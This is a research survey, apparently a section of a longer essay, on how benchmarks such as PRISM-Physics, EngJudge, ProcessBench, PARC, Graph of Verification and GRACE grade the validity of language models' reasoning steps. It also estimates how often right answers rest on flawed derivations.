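Such scores are easier to interpret with a baseline for accidental matches, which *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder et al., 2025) provides for engineering problems. Its program generates each problem together with the intermediate values, called milestones, of one worked solution. For four of the models tested, solutions with wrong final answers contained 46% to 59% of the milestones, while accidental matches would account for at most 17.5%. Partial progress is evidently real and often large, though its exact size depends on the choice of milestones.

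### Do human graders agree with ancestor credit?

To check their scorer, Zhao and colleagues had physics experts grade DeepSeek-V3's solutions to 70 problems. Two experts graded each solution, and a third settled large disagreements. The team then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each automatic scorer's ranking of the solutions matched the experts' ranking. Tau was 0.346 for ancestor credit, 0.294 for a language-model judge that gave only 0 or 1, and 0.213 for an earlier step-by-step method.

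These figures are all fairly low. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.346 means that the scorer and the experts put two solutions in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for the simple judge and 50% by chance. The paper says its method is clearly better, but its significance tests show only that each method agrees with the experts better than chance. They don't compare the methods with each other, and with 70 problems a difference of 0.05 in tau could easily be luck.

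### When one error lowers several scores

PRISM-Physics uses its graph to pass credit back from later formulas to earlier ones, so the graph can only raise a score. EngJudge, the scorer in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026), instead uses a graph to pass the effect of an error forward to later stages, so the graph can only lower a score.

The test covers 696 engineering problems with diagrams. Models must write their solutions in eight stages, including assumptions, choice of equations, calculation and final answer. A language-model judge starts each stage at 10 points and deducts 2, 4, 7 or 10 for each error. If $Y_t$ is the judge's score for stage $t$, the final score for that stage is

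$$S_t = Y_t \times \frac{\text{average final score of the stages it directly depends on}}{10}.$$

Suppose a model chooses a wrong equation, gets 3 out of 10 points for that stage, and then calculates without a mistake. If the calculation depends only on the choice of equation, its score is multiplied by 3/10 and falls from 10 to 3. The final answer is also wrong, and a large numerical error typically loses 7 points, leaving 3. Multiplying by 3/10 again reduces that to 0.9. The model loses most of the points for three stages because of one error.

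Wasiq and colleagues try to avoid "duplicate penalization" by leaving out edges between late stages whose scores fall together because of a shared earlier error. As a result, the graph deducts less than a simple chain, in which each stage depends on the one before. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.29 points with the chain and 5.03 with the graph, before other deductions. It averaged 7.19 without any dependencies, so the graph still penalises an error more than once overall.

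The argument for this adjustment is that engineers have little practical use for a correct calculation from a wrong equation. But the calculation is still valid, and its final score of 3 doesn't show that. A benchmark should publish the scores from both before and after adjustment, because they measure different things. Wasiq and colleagues publish both for each stage.

The reported correlation of 0.975 between EngJudge's scores and human scores is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the nine human evaluators never assigned scores of their own. They saw the automatic score and said whether it was too high, too low or about right. The researchers then created a "human" score by changing the automatic one by at most 2 points. If the automatic scores were widely spread, even random changes of that size would have produced a high correlation. Better evidence is that evaluators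 preferred the adjusted total to a plain average in two-thirds of blind comparisons.

Graders of mathematical proofs face the same problem, and they can give too much or too little credit. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader that penalized one conceptual error twice. It withheld marks for several items on the marking scheme because of the error, then deducted more marks by counting it as a major error. As a result, a proof with substantial progress could get 0 out of 7.

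*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reports the opposite mistake. A student modeled a problem about people and cupcakes with a badly defined graph, then applied a valid theorem to it. The theorem could prove nothing about the original problem, so the proof deserved no credit. Language-model graders that scored each item on the marking scheme separately and added up the points missed this.

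How many points to deduct for an error should depend on which later steps use it. If a proof has two independent halves, a mistake in one shouldn't reduce the credit for the other. If every later step relies on a bad definition, those steps may establish nothing. A reference graph can show which steps depend on which in the reference solution, but the dependencies in the student's argument may be different.

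### Valid routes that the reference leaves out

The ramp problem has another standard solution. If the ramp makes an angle $\theta$ with the ground, the block accelerates at $g\sin\theta$ over a distance $h/\sin\theta$, which also gives $v^2 = 2gh$. Under ancestor credit, a student who solves it this way and reaches the right answer gets 5/5. That is fair, although two of the five marks are for energy formulas that the student never used.

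If the same student stops after finding the acceleration, the score is 0/5. Another student who writes $E = mgh$ and stops hasn't got far either, but gets 1/5 because that equation is on the reference route. With ancestor credit, an alternative route earns marks only once it rejoins the reference solution.

Gull and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their score gives no credit for a milestone that a valid solution bypasses, so a solution that needs only one of three milestones gets 1/3. A language-model judge can mark a missing milestone as "not needed", but this verdict doesn't affect the score because the judge also gives it for values that the solution should have stated. Gull and colleagues therefore interpret the score as measuring how much of the reference route a model shows.

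Giving full credit to alternative routes means checking each step on its merits. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, did this with PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems whose sentences a program can translate into formal logic. Take the premises that Rex is a dog, that all dogs are mammals and that all mammals are animals. PrOntoQA distinguishes three kinds of acceptable step:

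- "Rex is a mammal" is strictly valid, because it takes one use of the basic rule that generated the problems.
- "All dogs are animals" is broadly valid. It follows logically, but it takes a rule that the generated proofs don't use.
- "Rex is an animal", written straight after the premises, skips a step. It follows by the basic rule, but only after two uses.

All three conclusions follow from the premises. A scorer that accepts only strictly valid steps tests whether the model follows a particular style of proof, while one that accepts all three tests validity in the ordinary sense. Saparov and He report both kinds of score, so readers can distinguish unusual but valid reasoning from real errors.

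PrOntoQA also marks steps that are valid but lead away from the reference proof. This distinction was important for the paper's main finding that the models were fairly good at individual steps but had trouble choosing between several valid ones and didn't explore the options systematically.

### Provable statements and valid steps

*ReEfBench* also gives credit for correct statements outside its reference solution. When a model writes a statement that isn't in the reference solution, a program works backwards from it, looking for a proof from the premises. If the program finds one, it labels the statement "derived" and estimates how many layers of inference separate it from the premises. Otherwise, it labels the statement "hallucination". Because the search is limited in time and depth, the program can miss a proof and give this label to a true statement.

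*ReEfBench* accepts alternative routes, but it checks whether a statement is provable, not whether the model's own step supports it. Suppose the premises are that Alex is an orange cat and that all cats are carnivores. If a model writes "Alex is orange, so Alex is a carnivore", *ReEfBench* counts the true conclusion as derived even though the step is invalid. It also counts the conclusion as derived if the model wrongly assumes that Alex is a dog and validly infers that Alex is a carnivore from the claim that all dogs are carnivores.

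The depth score also gives partial credit, and it can be very high even when answers are often wrong. On the hardest problems, which have 11 layers of inference, Qwen3-235B-Instruct reached an average depth of 9.96 but got only 30% of the answers right. Claude Opus 4.5 in thinking mode reached 10.27 and got 63% right. The depth score has the same weakness as ancestor credit, because a statement that appears in the reference solution receives its full depth even if the model never derived it.

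### Problems with several known proofs

*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with alternative routes by generating problems for which every proof is known and by checking a model's steps without comparing them with any of those proofs.

Each of the 900 problems has between 2 and 19 proofs. A program works backwards from the conclusion, adding premises that imply it. It then returns to intermediate conclusions and adds other ways to reach them. A language model turns the result into a story. In one example, Emma can enter a vault with a PIN, her fingerprint or a security escort.

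Wu and colleagues count proofs by the premises they need. Each proof corresponds to a set of given facts that is enough to establish the conclusion, but would not be if any one fact were removed. Two arguments that use the same facts in different ways therefore count as one proof.

To check a solution, a language model translates each step into the notation of Prover9, an automated theorem prover. Prover9 then tests whether the step follows from the premises cited for it. A second test checks whether the conclusion follows from the given facts used in the solution. The claim that Alex is a carnivore because he is orange would fail the first test. A valid step from an invented premise would pass the first test, but the second should catch the problem if the conclusion depends on that premise.

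The best version of this checker, which used no reference proof, agreed with human experts on 98.80% of steps and 95.22% of complete proofs. Wu and colleagues also gave three language-model judges a reference proof and asked them to grade the same solutions. The highest agreement among these judges was 87.19% for steps and 83.91% for proofs. The checker had an advantage, however, because the problems began as formal logic.

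### Do models settle on one route?

The team asked each model for as many independent proofs as possible. The table gives the percentage of problems for which a model found at least one valid proof, the percentage for which it found a proof of the shortest possible length, and the average percentage of the known proofs that it found:

| Model | Any proof | A shortest proof | Share of all proofs |
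|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 96.1% | 80.3% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with thinking | 91.2% | 70.2% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 61.0% | 34.4% | 16.5% |
| o3 | 58.3% | 39.4% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.6% | 13.6% | 6.0% |

Wu and colleagues' conclusion that models commit early to one route and fail to explore others fits the weaker models better than the strongest. On problems with at least eight proofs, Gemini found 48.5% of the proofs on average, which is about four or more per problem. It missed many routes but didn't settle on one. The study counts the proofs a model wrote down, so it can't show how early the model stopped looking for others. Newer models may well find more.

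The gap between the first two columns matters more for scoring. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp found a valid proof for 61.0% of the problems but a shortest one for only 34.4%. A benchmark that accepted only shortest proofs would reject DeepSeek's work on about 44% of the problems it had solved, and Gemini's on about 16%. A benchmark with a single reference proof could reject even more, because a problem can have several shortest proofs.

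### When to require a match

Requiring a match with a reference graph is fair if the benchmark accepts every valid route or the task prescribes one. Benchmarks of generated logic problems can accept every valid route. A task prescribes a route when it requires a particular method, or when the model receives fixed statements and only has to draw the edges between them.

Most natural problems meet neither condition. For these, a reference graph is better used as an aid to checking, and a mismatch alone shouldn't lower the mark. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) applies this principle to marking schemes. Its schemes must work for any valid solution. They also require explicit links between steps, so a correct answer that the earlier steps don't support doesn't earn full marks.

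Leaving out the reference is risky when the grader is a language model. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* compared an o3 grader with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. In over 60% of cases, the grader gave a higher score without them. Among the 20 largest disagreements, 80% involved proofs that were well presented but had fundamental logical errors.

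If a student's solution to the ramp problem never mentions energy, a grader with the reference solution should check whether $g\sin\theta$ is the right acceleration and whether $v^2 = 2gh$ follows from it. If both are correct, the student should not lose credit for omitting the energy formulas. If the student writes only the final formula, the grader has no steps to check, so the solution should earn credit for the answer but not for a derivation.

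## Does knowing a step's premises help to find invalid steps?

To check whether a step is valid, you need to know what it is supposed to follow from. Many collections of marked solutions don't record this. Their annotators see each solution as a numbered list and mark either every step as correct or incorrect, or only the earliest error. Such labels take less work to produce than a reasoning graph, but they don't show which later steps depend on an error.

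### What a first-error label leaves out

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for the earliest error in each of 3,400 maths solutions from language models. The experts did not label any steps after that error, because it is debatable whether a later step is correct. For example, if a step finds x = 2 when x is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still uses the wrong value.

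Even this limited task was hard for experts. The team had up to five experts check each solution, kept it only if three agreed about it, and discarded about 30% of the solutions. The first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest source.

A first-error label doesn't show which steps after the first error are valid. In one problem in *Graph of Verification*, a runner called Finley starts a race in 1st place, falls back 5 places, moves ahead 2, falls back 3 and moves ahead 1. The solution correctly puts her in 6th place after the first change. It then adds 2 instead of subtracting, which puts her in 8th. The next step is valid, because falling back 3 places from 8th gives 11th. The last step repeats the earlier mistake by adding 1, which puts her in 12th. A first-error label marks only the step that ends in 8th place.

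### Three ways to label the same solution

The problem about Oliver's training shows how much the labels depend on the convention. Monday's 4 hours are given, and a model has to work out the other three days and the total. Suppose it makes an arithmetic slip in step 2:

| Step | First-error marking | Local validity | Inherited error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wednesday: 2 × 4 = 8 | before the error | valid | correct |
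| 2. Tuesday: 4 − 2 = 3 | first error | invalid | new error |
| 3. Thursday: 2 × 3 = 6 | no label | valid | inherited error |
| 4. Monday and Wednesday: 4 + 8 = 12 | no label | valid | correct |
| 5. Total: 12 + 3 + 6 = 21 | no label | valid | inherited error |

Local validity depends only on whether a step follows from its premises, so four of the five steps pass. Under the inherited-error convention, a step also fails if one of its ancestors is wrong, so only two pass. Two annotators who agree completely about the logic of this solution could therefore report different results if they use different conventions, with one marking 80% of the steps correct and the other 40%.

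A program can work out the last column from the local labels and the edges by starting at step 2 and following the edges 2→3, 2→5 and 3→5. It can't do this from the labels alone, because they don't show that step 3 uses the wrong number and step 4 doesn't.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the strict convention, which counts a step as incorrect if it contains a mistake or follows from an earlier mistake. This matches maths competitions, where only a fully correct solution earns full marks, rather than the many school exams that give credit for correct work after a mistake. Experts labelled 1,860 steps in 200 competition-level solutions and marked 780 (42%) as incorrect, counting both new and inherited errors.

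The strict convention may also inflate checkers' scores. GPT-5's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect items) was 86.5% when it labelled every step, but 70.6% when it had to identify the first error. Once a solution has gone wrong, many later steps are incorrect too, so a checker that detects the error one step late still gets most of the labels right.

### AudioProcessBench's rule for inherited errors

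*AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) states its convention in more detail. It contains 3,872 solutions to questions about sound recordings, with 23,497 labelled steps. A step that only restates an earlier error counts as correct, but a step that uses the error as a premise counts as incorrect and takes the same error type as the original mistake. For example, if a model reports a dog's bark that isn't in the recording and later uses the bark to choose an answer, both steps count as errors about which sounds are present.

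This rule keeps the cause of a failure visible, but it makes the totals harder to interpret. About 41% of the steps are incorrect, and the published breakdown by type doesn't separate original errors from inherited ones.

Under the instructions given to the two language models that drafted the labels, a false claim counts as correct if no later step relies on it and it isn't part of the final answer. For example, if a solution to the clips problem included the false remark that 48 is a perfect square but never used it, an annotator following this rule would mark the remark as correct. A "correct" label in this benchmark therefore doesn't always mean that a step is true or valid.

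Scores for finding the first error and for finding all errors aren't directly comparable either, because random labels would have scored 2.6 out of 100 for first errors and 44.2 for all errors. The best checker tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 63.5 for first errors and 74.8 for all errors, so it beat chance by twice as many points on first errors, despite its lower score.

### Judging facts and logic separately

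An earlier dataset, REVEAL, has separate labels for several questions that a single correctness label combines. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset, which contains step-by-step answers to general-knowledge questions. Annotators decided whether each step was relevant and whether it stated a fact, drew a conclusion or did both. They then compared facts with Wikipedia passages and checked whether conclusions followed from the earlier steps.

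Annotators assumed that all the stated facts were true when they judged the logic of a step. For example, one answer gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The conclusion follows from these figures, so the logic is correct. The step is valid but unsound, because the figure for Texas is wrong.

REVEAL still labels the logic of steps that come after a false fact, but it treats the logic of steps after an invalid step as undefined. In Oliver's solution, steps 3, 4 and 5 would therefore have no logic label, even though step 4 doesn't use the error.

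In the main set of 1,002 answers, 77.3% had at least one step that the passages didn't fully support, and 18.5% had a logically incorrect step. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were true, so the first figure overstates the number of false claims. These true steps were often marked unsupported because the search had missed the right passage, or because the passage supported the step only with further background knowledge. Agreement between annotators was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic.

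REVEAL provided early evidence for checking solutions in pieces. All four language models tested were better at recognising flawed answers when a program combined their separate judgments of each step than when they judged the whole answer at once. PaLM 2-L's score rose from 61.9 to 76.4. But the models still saw all the earlier steps when they judged the logic, so the experiment didn't test whether knowing a step's premises helps.

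### Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, tested this directly. Their method, PARC, turns an ordinary solution into a reasoning graph and then uses the graph to check it:

1. A model identifies which earlier steps each step uses.
2. A model checks each step on its own for mathematical errors, such as a wrong sum.
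3. A model checks whether the step is logically consistent with its premises, without seeing the unrelated steps.
4. A program follows the edges and finds steps that passed both checks but have a faulty premise.

Mukherjee and colleagues call a mistake in the step itself a native error. They call a valid step with a faulty premise an accumulation error, which is the inherited error in the table about Oliver. Oliver's step 2 would fail the arithmetic check. Step 3 would pass both checks, because 2 × 3 is 6, and the program would then mark it as an accumulation error. Step 4 would stay correct.

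The paper defines a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. Here "verify" must mean "decide whether the step is correct", because no set of premises is enough to derive an invalid conclusion.

### The PERL dataset

To test the method, the team built a dataset called PERL from four collections of maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the solutions. The team selected about 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong answers from each collection. GPT-4o then created a third group by planting errors in the solutions with right answers and adjusting the later steps to match.

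PERL contains 607 solutions. OpenAI's o1-preview chose the reference premises and labelled the errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found problems with the premises in four and with the error labels in five. The premise problems were mostly extra premises rather than missing ones.

Of the 3,639 labelled steps, 2,134 were correct, 764 had native errors and 741 had accumulation errors. Accumulation errors, which are valid steps with faulty premises, made up nearly half of the steps counted as wrong. Marking only the first error would leave all 741 unlabelled, because an accumulation error can only come after a native one.

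### How well models identify premises

For the premises that each model chose, the table gives precision (the share that were right) and then recall (the share of the reference premises that the model found), as percentages.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 / 89 | 51 / 82 | 55 / 80 | 54 / 81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81 / 98 | 70 / 97 | 71 / 97 | 73 / 96 |
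| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67 / 64 | 56 / 60 | 63 / 73 | 56 / 62 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84 / 95 | 73 / 89 | 74 / 91 | 76 / 91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73 / 86 | 58 / 69 | 60 / 74 | 61 / 77 |
| GPT-4o | 86 / 94 | 69 / 90 | 71 / 92 | 75 / 90 |

Recall matters more than precision here, because an extra premise only gives the checker a little more to read, while a missing one can make a valid step impossible to verify. The larger models found around 90% or more of the premises, while Qwen 2.5 7B missed between 25% and 40%.

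These results come from asking for all of a step's premises at once. Asking about each pair of steps separately takes 45 questions for a ten-step solution. On GSM8K solutions with right answers, this raised GPT-4o's recall from 94% to 99% but lowered its precision from 89% to 75%. The model often marked more distant ancestors as direct premises. On the solutions with planted errors, its recall also fell, from 95% to 79%.

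### How much the premises improved error detection

In the comparison condition, a model saw all the steps so far and gave the current one a label in a single judgment. With PARC, it first found the premises and then checked the step against them. Each cell shows the accuracy of the labels (correct, native error or accumulation error) with all the earlier steps and then with PARC:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
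|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 → 64.5 | 60.2 → 54.9 | 55.1 → 59.2 | 59.5 → 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 → 81.9 | 69.8 → 75.5 | 63.5 → 72.5 | 69.5 → 76.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.9 → 69.7 | 56.3 → 66.0 | 55.9 → 65.4 | 56.3 → 68.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 63.6 → 79.4 | 65.1 → 75.6 | 63.1 → 70.3 | 65.0 → 77.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1 → 80.6 | 67.5 → 77.3 | 62.5 → 74.4 | 62.2 → 78.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7 → 72.3 | 63.0 → 69.5 | 64.6 → 69.9 | 64.5 → 72.5 |
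| GPT-4o | 68.5 → 79.8 | 66.5 → 76.5 | 68.6 → 73.0 | 69.4 → 79.4 |

Accuracy rose in 27 of the 28 comparisons. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 6 to 16 points, but the changes ranged from a loss of 5.3 points, for the smallest Llama on MATH, to a gain of 17.5 points.

The gain was far from even across types of step. These are the results for GSM8K solutions with wrong answers:

| Model and method | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
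|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, PARC | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, PARC | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

By far the largest improvement is on accumulation errors. But with PARC, a program finds these errors by following the edges, so the model doesn't have to detect them. In the comparison condition, a model also got no credit for flagging such a step if it labelled the error as native. The gain on accumulation errors is therefore good evidence that edges help with labelling, but weak evidence that a shorter context helps a model to check steps more accurately.

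The gains on native errors, 14 points for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o, are better evidence for that. But for these errors PARC both hides irrelevant steps and replaces one broad judgment with two narrow ones, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each change contributed.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) also reports that existing methods can't reliably detect errors that spread from one step to another. Its method scores the soundness of each claim in turn. The scores depend on how well a model judges whether one statement follows from others, and they can't locate an error inside a single claim.

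PERL also shows that planted errors are a poor substitute for natural ones. With PARC, GPT-4o labelled 86.7% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with planted errors, but only 65.2% in solutions with natural errors.

### Checking in dependency order

*Graph of Verification* puts the steps of the reasoning graph in topological order and has a model check them one at a time, so that a step's premises have already passed before the model checks the step itself. Each check can cover a single statement or a block, such as a paragraph. The user also chooses how much earlier text to give the model.

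The method helped most on number triangles. Starting with a row of numbers, a program adds each pair of neighbours to make the next row, until one number is left. In about half the triangles, the program changes a digit in one of the sums. On triangles with eight starting numbers, which have 28 sums, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 49.5 when it checked the whole calculation at once and 98.1 when it checked each sum separately. With two starting numbers, which give only one sum, the scores were nearly equal.

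This is strong evidence that a long text can distract a checker, but it is a very easy case for hiding context because each sum contains everything needed to check it. The model saw only the sum, so it would have missed a number copied wrongly from the row above, but the program never planted errors of that kind.

For ordinary solutions, the team chose almost the opposite settings. The model checked a paragraph at a time and saw all the earlier paragraphs that had passed, because the team considered the extraction of premises too fragile for loosely written text. The table gives F1 on *ProcessBench*, here the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawless solutions and on solutions with an error:

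| Model and source of problems | Whole solution at once | PARC | *Graph of Verification* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 47.3 | 47.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 34.6 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, GSM8K | 59.8 | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, MATH | 49.4 | 66.5 | 72.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, GSM8K | 75.6 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MATH | 60.7 | 66.5 | 75.2 |

These results support checking solutions piece by piece, but they provide little evidence about whether graphs help. The model doesn't need any edges if it is given the paragraphs in their original order, each with all the earlier ones. The method also stops at the first error, so in Oliver's solution it would never reach step 4, although that step's premises are fine.

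Checking in pieces also costs more. The cost rose from $0.10 to $0.36 for the GSM8K solutions and almost tenfold for the number triangles.

### Missing premises or distracting text?

Showing a checker only a step's premises is risky because omitting one can make a valid step look invalid. If a model is given "48 + 24 = 72 clips altogether" without the step that produced the 24, it may reasonably mark the step invalid because the 24 is unexplained. The chance of an omission grows with the number of premises. If a step has two premises and a model finds each with an independent probability of 90%, it will miss at least one 19% of the time.

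PARC produced more false alarms. On MATH solutions with right answers, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 51.0%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 96.2% to 77.9%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 98.6% to 91.8%.

Missing premises explain little of this. When Mukherjee and colleagues supplied the reference premises from o1-preview, the two Llama models scored 51.7% and 78.1%, almost the same as with the premises they found themselves. GPT-4o scored 90.7%, slightly lower than with its own premises. Missing premises seem to have mattered more on MetaMathQA, where supplying the reference premises recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss.

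The graph may be part of the cause, because it spreads false alarms as well as real errors. If Oliver's solution had no mistake in step 2 and a checker wrongly rejected step 1, steps 4 and 5 would be labeled accumulation errors, so one wrong judgment would produce three wrong labels. This would also explain why the weakest checker lost the most.

*Graph of Verification* scores 6 to 12 points higher than PARC in the table, but this does not settle whether showing more text is better. The PARC figures come from a public reply to PARC's reviewers, not from a new run under the same conditions. *ProcessBench* also scores only the first error, so it leaves out the accumulation errors on which PARC gained most.

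More recent evidence favours stating the premises, if a model does so carefully. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had a model rewrite each proof as short modules, each stating its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. A model checks each module separately, assuming that any results the module cites are correct, and another stage turns the reports from these checks into a verdict.

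In one proof, an early result is that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, but the set could contain 1 and −2. The two claims are easy to confuse in a long proof. The rewritten version puts the exact premise beside the lemma, and the checker caught the mistake.

On *Hard2Verify*, with eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, this method found roughly 90% of the faulty steps, about as many as a judge that read the whole proof, and wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. On 16 research-level proofs with 24 known errors, a single run with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for the whole-proof judge, at almost equal precision. The difference is only about three errors, so this comparison needs a larger test.

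The team also tried two simpler methods on *Hard2Verify*. In one, the model judged each original step with the full solution in view, and in the other it saw only the step. Both did worse than the complete method, which fits both sides of the argument that a checker can have too much text or too little. But the rewritten proofs gave better results than the originals even when a model judged each proof in a single pass, so part of the benefit comes from making the premises explicit rather than from hiding the other steps.

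When a model rewrites a solution, it may repair a faulty argument or damage a sound one. Barkallah and colleagues had a model compare the rewrite with the original and correct any differences, and the results were worse without this check. PARC avoids the problem by keeping the wording of each step, but it also doesn't add premises that the solution left unstated.

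## How often do right answers rest on invalid steps?

A solution's answer is right or wrong, and its derivation is sound or flawed. Suppose 100 solutions divide up like this:

| Derivation | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Flawed | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Of the 40 flawed solutions, 20 still end in the right answer, a survival rate of 50%. Those 20 make up 25% of the 80 right answers, which is the hidden-flaw rate. The hidden-flaw rate matters more to someone who has a right answer and wants to know whether to trust the steps behind it.

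The table has no sound solutions with wrong answers because a sound derivation that answers the question can't end in a wrong answer. Real data may contain a few, because annotators miss errors and models sometimes answer a different question.

The survival rate alone can't tell you the hidden-flaw rate, which also depends on how common flaws are. If $f$ is the share of solutions that are flawed, $s$ is the survival rate, and every sound solution is right, then

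$$\text{hidden-flaw rate} = \frac{fs}{fs + (1-f)}.$$

If half of flawed solutions still reach the right answer, then about 5% of right answers come from flawed solutions when a tenth of all solutions are flawed, and 67% do when four-fifths are.

*DAG-Math* counts right answers whose reasoning includes an unused statement, and STREET counts right answers whose reasoning graph differs from the annotators', so their gaps measure neither of these rates.

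### Right answers with unsupported steps

Pham and colleagues checked whether the text supplied with a question supports each step of a solution. Their benchmark, GRACE, draws on four datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMHQA require models to connect facts from several Wikipedia passages. ReClor, from American admission tests, and LogiQA, from Chinese civil service exams, require deductions from a short passage. The team tried to remove questions that need information from outside the passage, such as those about what would weaken an argument. This filter excluded 65% of ReClor and, combined with a minimum passage length, 52% of LogiQA.

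Ten models wrote 160,000 solutions, and three models judged every step. For the test set, the team chose 437 solutions on which the judges disagreed, containing 2,044 steps in total. Two people labelled each solution independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.82 on whether a step was supported and 0.75 on the type of error.

The labels fall into two tracks. The Inference track is for errors of logic and covers ReClor and LogiQA. In one example, the model concludes that every advance in genetic research raises ethical dilemmas, when the passage states that almost all do. The Grounding track is for errors of fact and covers the two Wikipedia datasets. One such error is naming the Russians as winners of a battle that, according to the passage, the French won.

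GRACE has no reference graphs. Annotators compared each step with the text but didn't record which earlier steps it used, so the labels don't show whether the answer depended on an unsupported step.

Of the solutions with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This is a survival rate, so it doesn't mean that half of the right answers had a flaw. The paper doesn't give the number of flawed solutions, which the hidden-flaw rate requires, but its other figures set rough limits:

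| Track | Unsupported steps | Answer score | Survival rate | Hidden-flaw rate (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 29–31% | 69–71% | 47.3% | 20–38% |
| Grounding | 44–49% | 60–62% | 51.6% | 39–68% |

The upper limit for Inference assumes that every solution without a flaw was right. About 30% of all answers were wrong, and 52.7% of flawed solutions ended wrong, so at most 57% of the solutions were flawed. The lower limit assumes that flawed solutions were no longer than the others. At least 30% of the solutions must then be flawed, because they contain all the unsupported steps. Multiplying each limit by the share of flawed solutions that still ended right, then dividing by the share of all answers that were right, shows that between 20% and 38% of right answers came from flawed solutions. These limits are rough, partly because the answer score gives partial credit for overlapping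 words.

These figures come from solutions that were hard to judge, and they may not apply to ordinary ones. Judges probably disagree more about subtle errors, which may also be less likely to make the final answer wrong.

An unsupported step can also be true. One question asks for the main international airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. The passages don't include the city, so Qwen3.5-27B added that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda. The annotators marked the step as unsupported because the district isn't in the passages, but most readers would accept it. This kind of error, which also includes invented facts, makes up 46.2% of the errors on the Grounding track. The Inference track's 47.3% is therefore the better estimate of how often right answers rest on invalid steps.

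Most of the ten models are small or medium-sized open models. The share of unsupported steps ranged from 16.1% for Gemma 4 31B to 58.1% for GPT-4o mini, but the survival rate is an average over all ten. Pham and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only as graders of other models' steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best grader, with an F1 score of 81.5% for finding unsupported steps.

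### Right answers with flawed derivations

In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 18 experts label about 2,530 responses to college-level science, maths and engineering problems. The experts separately labelled whether the final answer matched the reference answer and whether the whole response was correct, which required a sound derivation leading to the answer. They didn't label individual steps or use a reference graph.

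The paper calls a right answer with a flawed derivation a "lucky guess". In its example, a model has to find the area of a circle of radius 2. It uses the circumference formula, $2\pi r$, and gets $4\pi$, which happens to equal the area.

Lucky guesses made up 16.98% of the responses. Like the 20 in 100 in the opening table, this is a share of all responses, so it is neither the survival rate nor the hidden-flaw rate. But the automatic graders' published scores make it possible to estimate both rates.

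GPT-5 in thinking mode had an accuracy $A$ of 88.1% and an F1 score $F$ of 86.7% when it judged whether whole responses were correct. The share of responses that it rightly accepted is therefore

$$\frac{F(1-A)}{2(1-F)} = \frac{0.867 \times 0.119}{2 \times 0.133} \approx 0.39.$$

It misjudged another 12%. Some or all of those may have been correct responses that it rejected, so between 39% and 51% of the responses were fully correct. Another 17% were lucky guesses, so between 56% and 68% of the responses had right answers. The hidden-flaw rate is therefore between 25% and 30%. The survival rate is between 28% and 35% if every response with a wrong answer counts as flawed.

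These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary responses, because the team kept only responses that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged inconsistently across eight attempts. The paper's introduction gives the 16.98% figure without mentioning this selection, but the figure seems to describe the selected responses, because the graders' scores are consistent with 429 lucky guesses among 2,527 responses, which is 16.98%.

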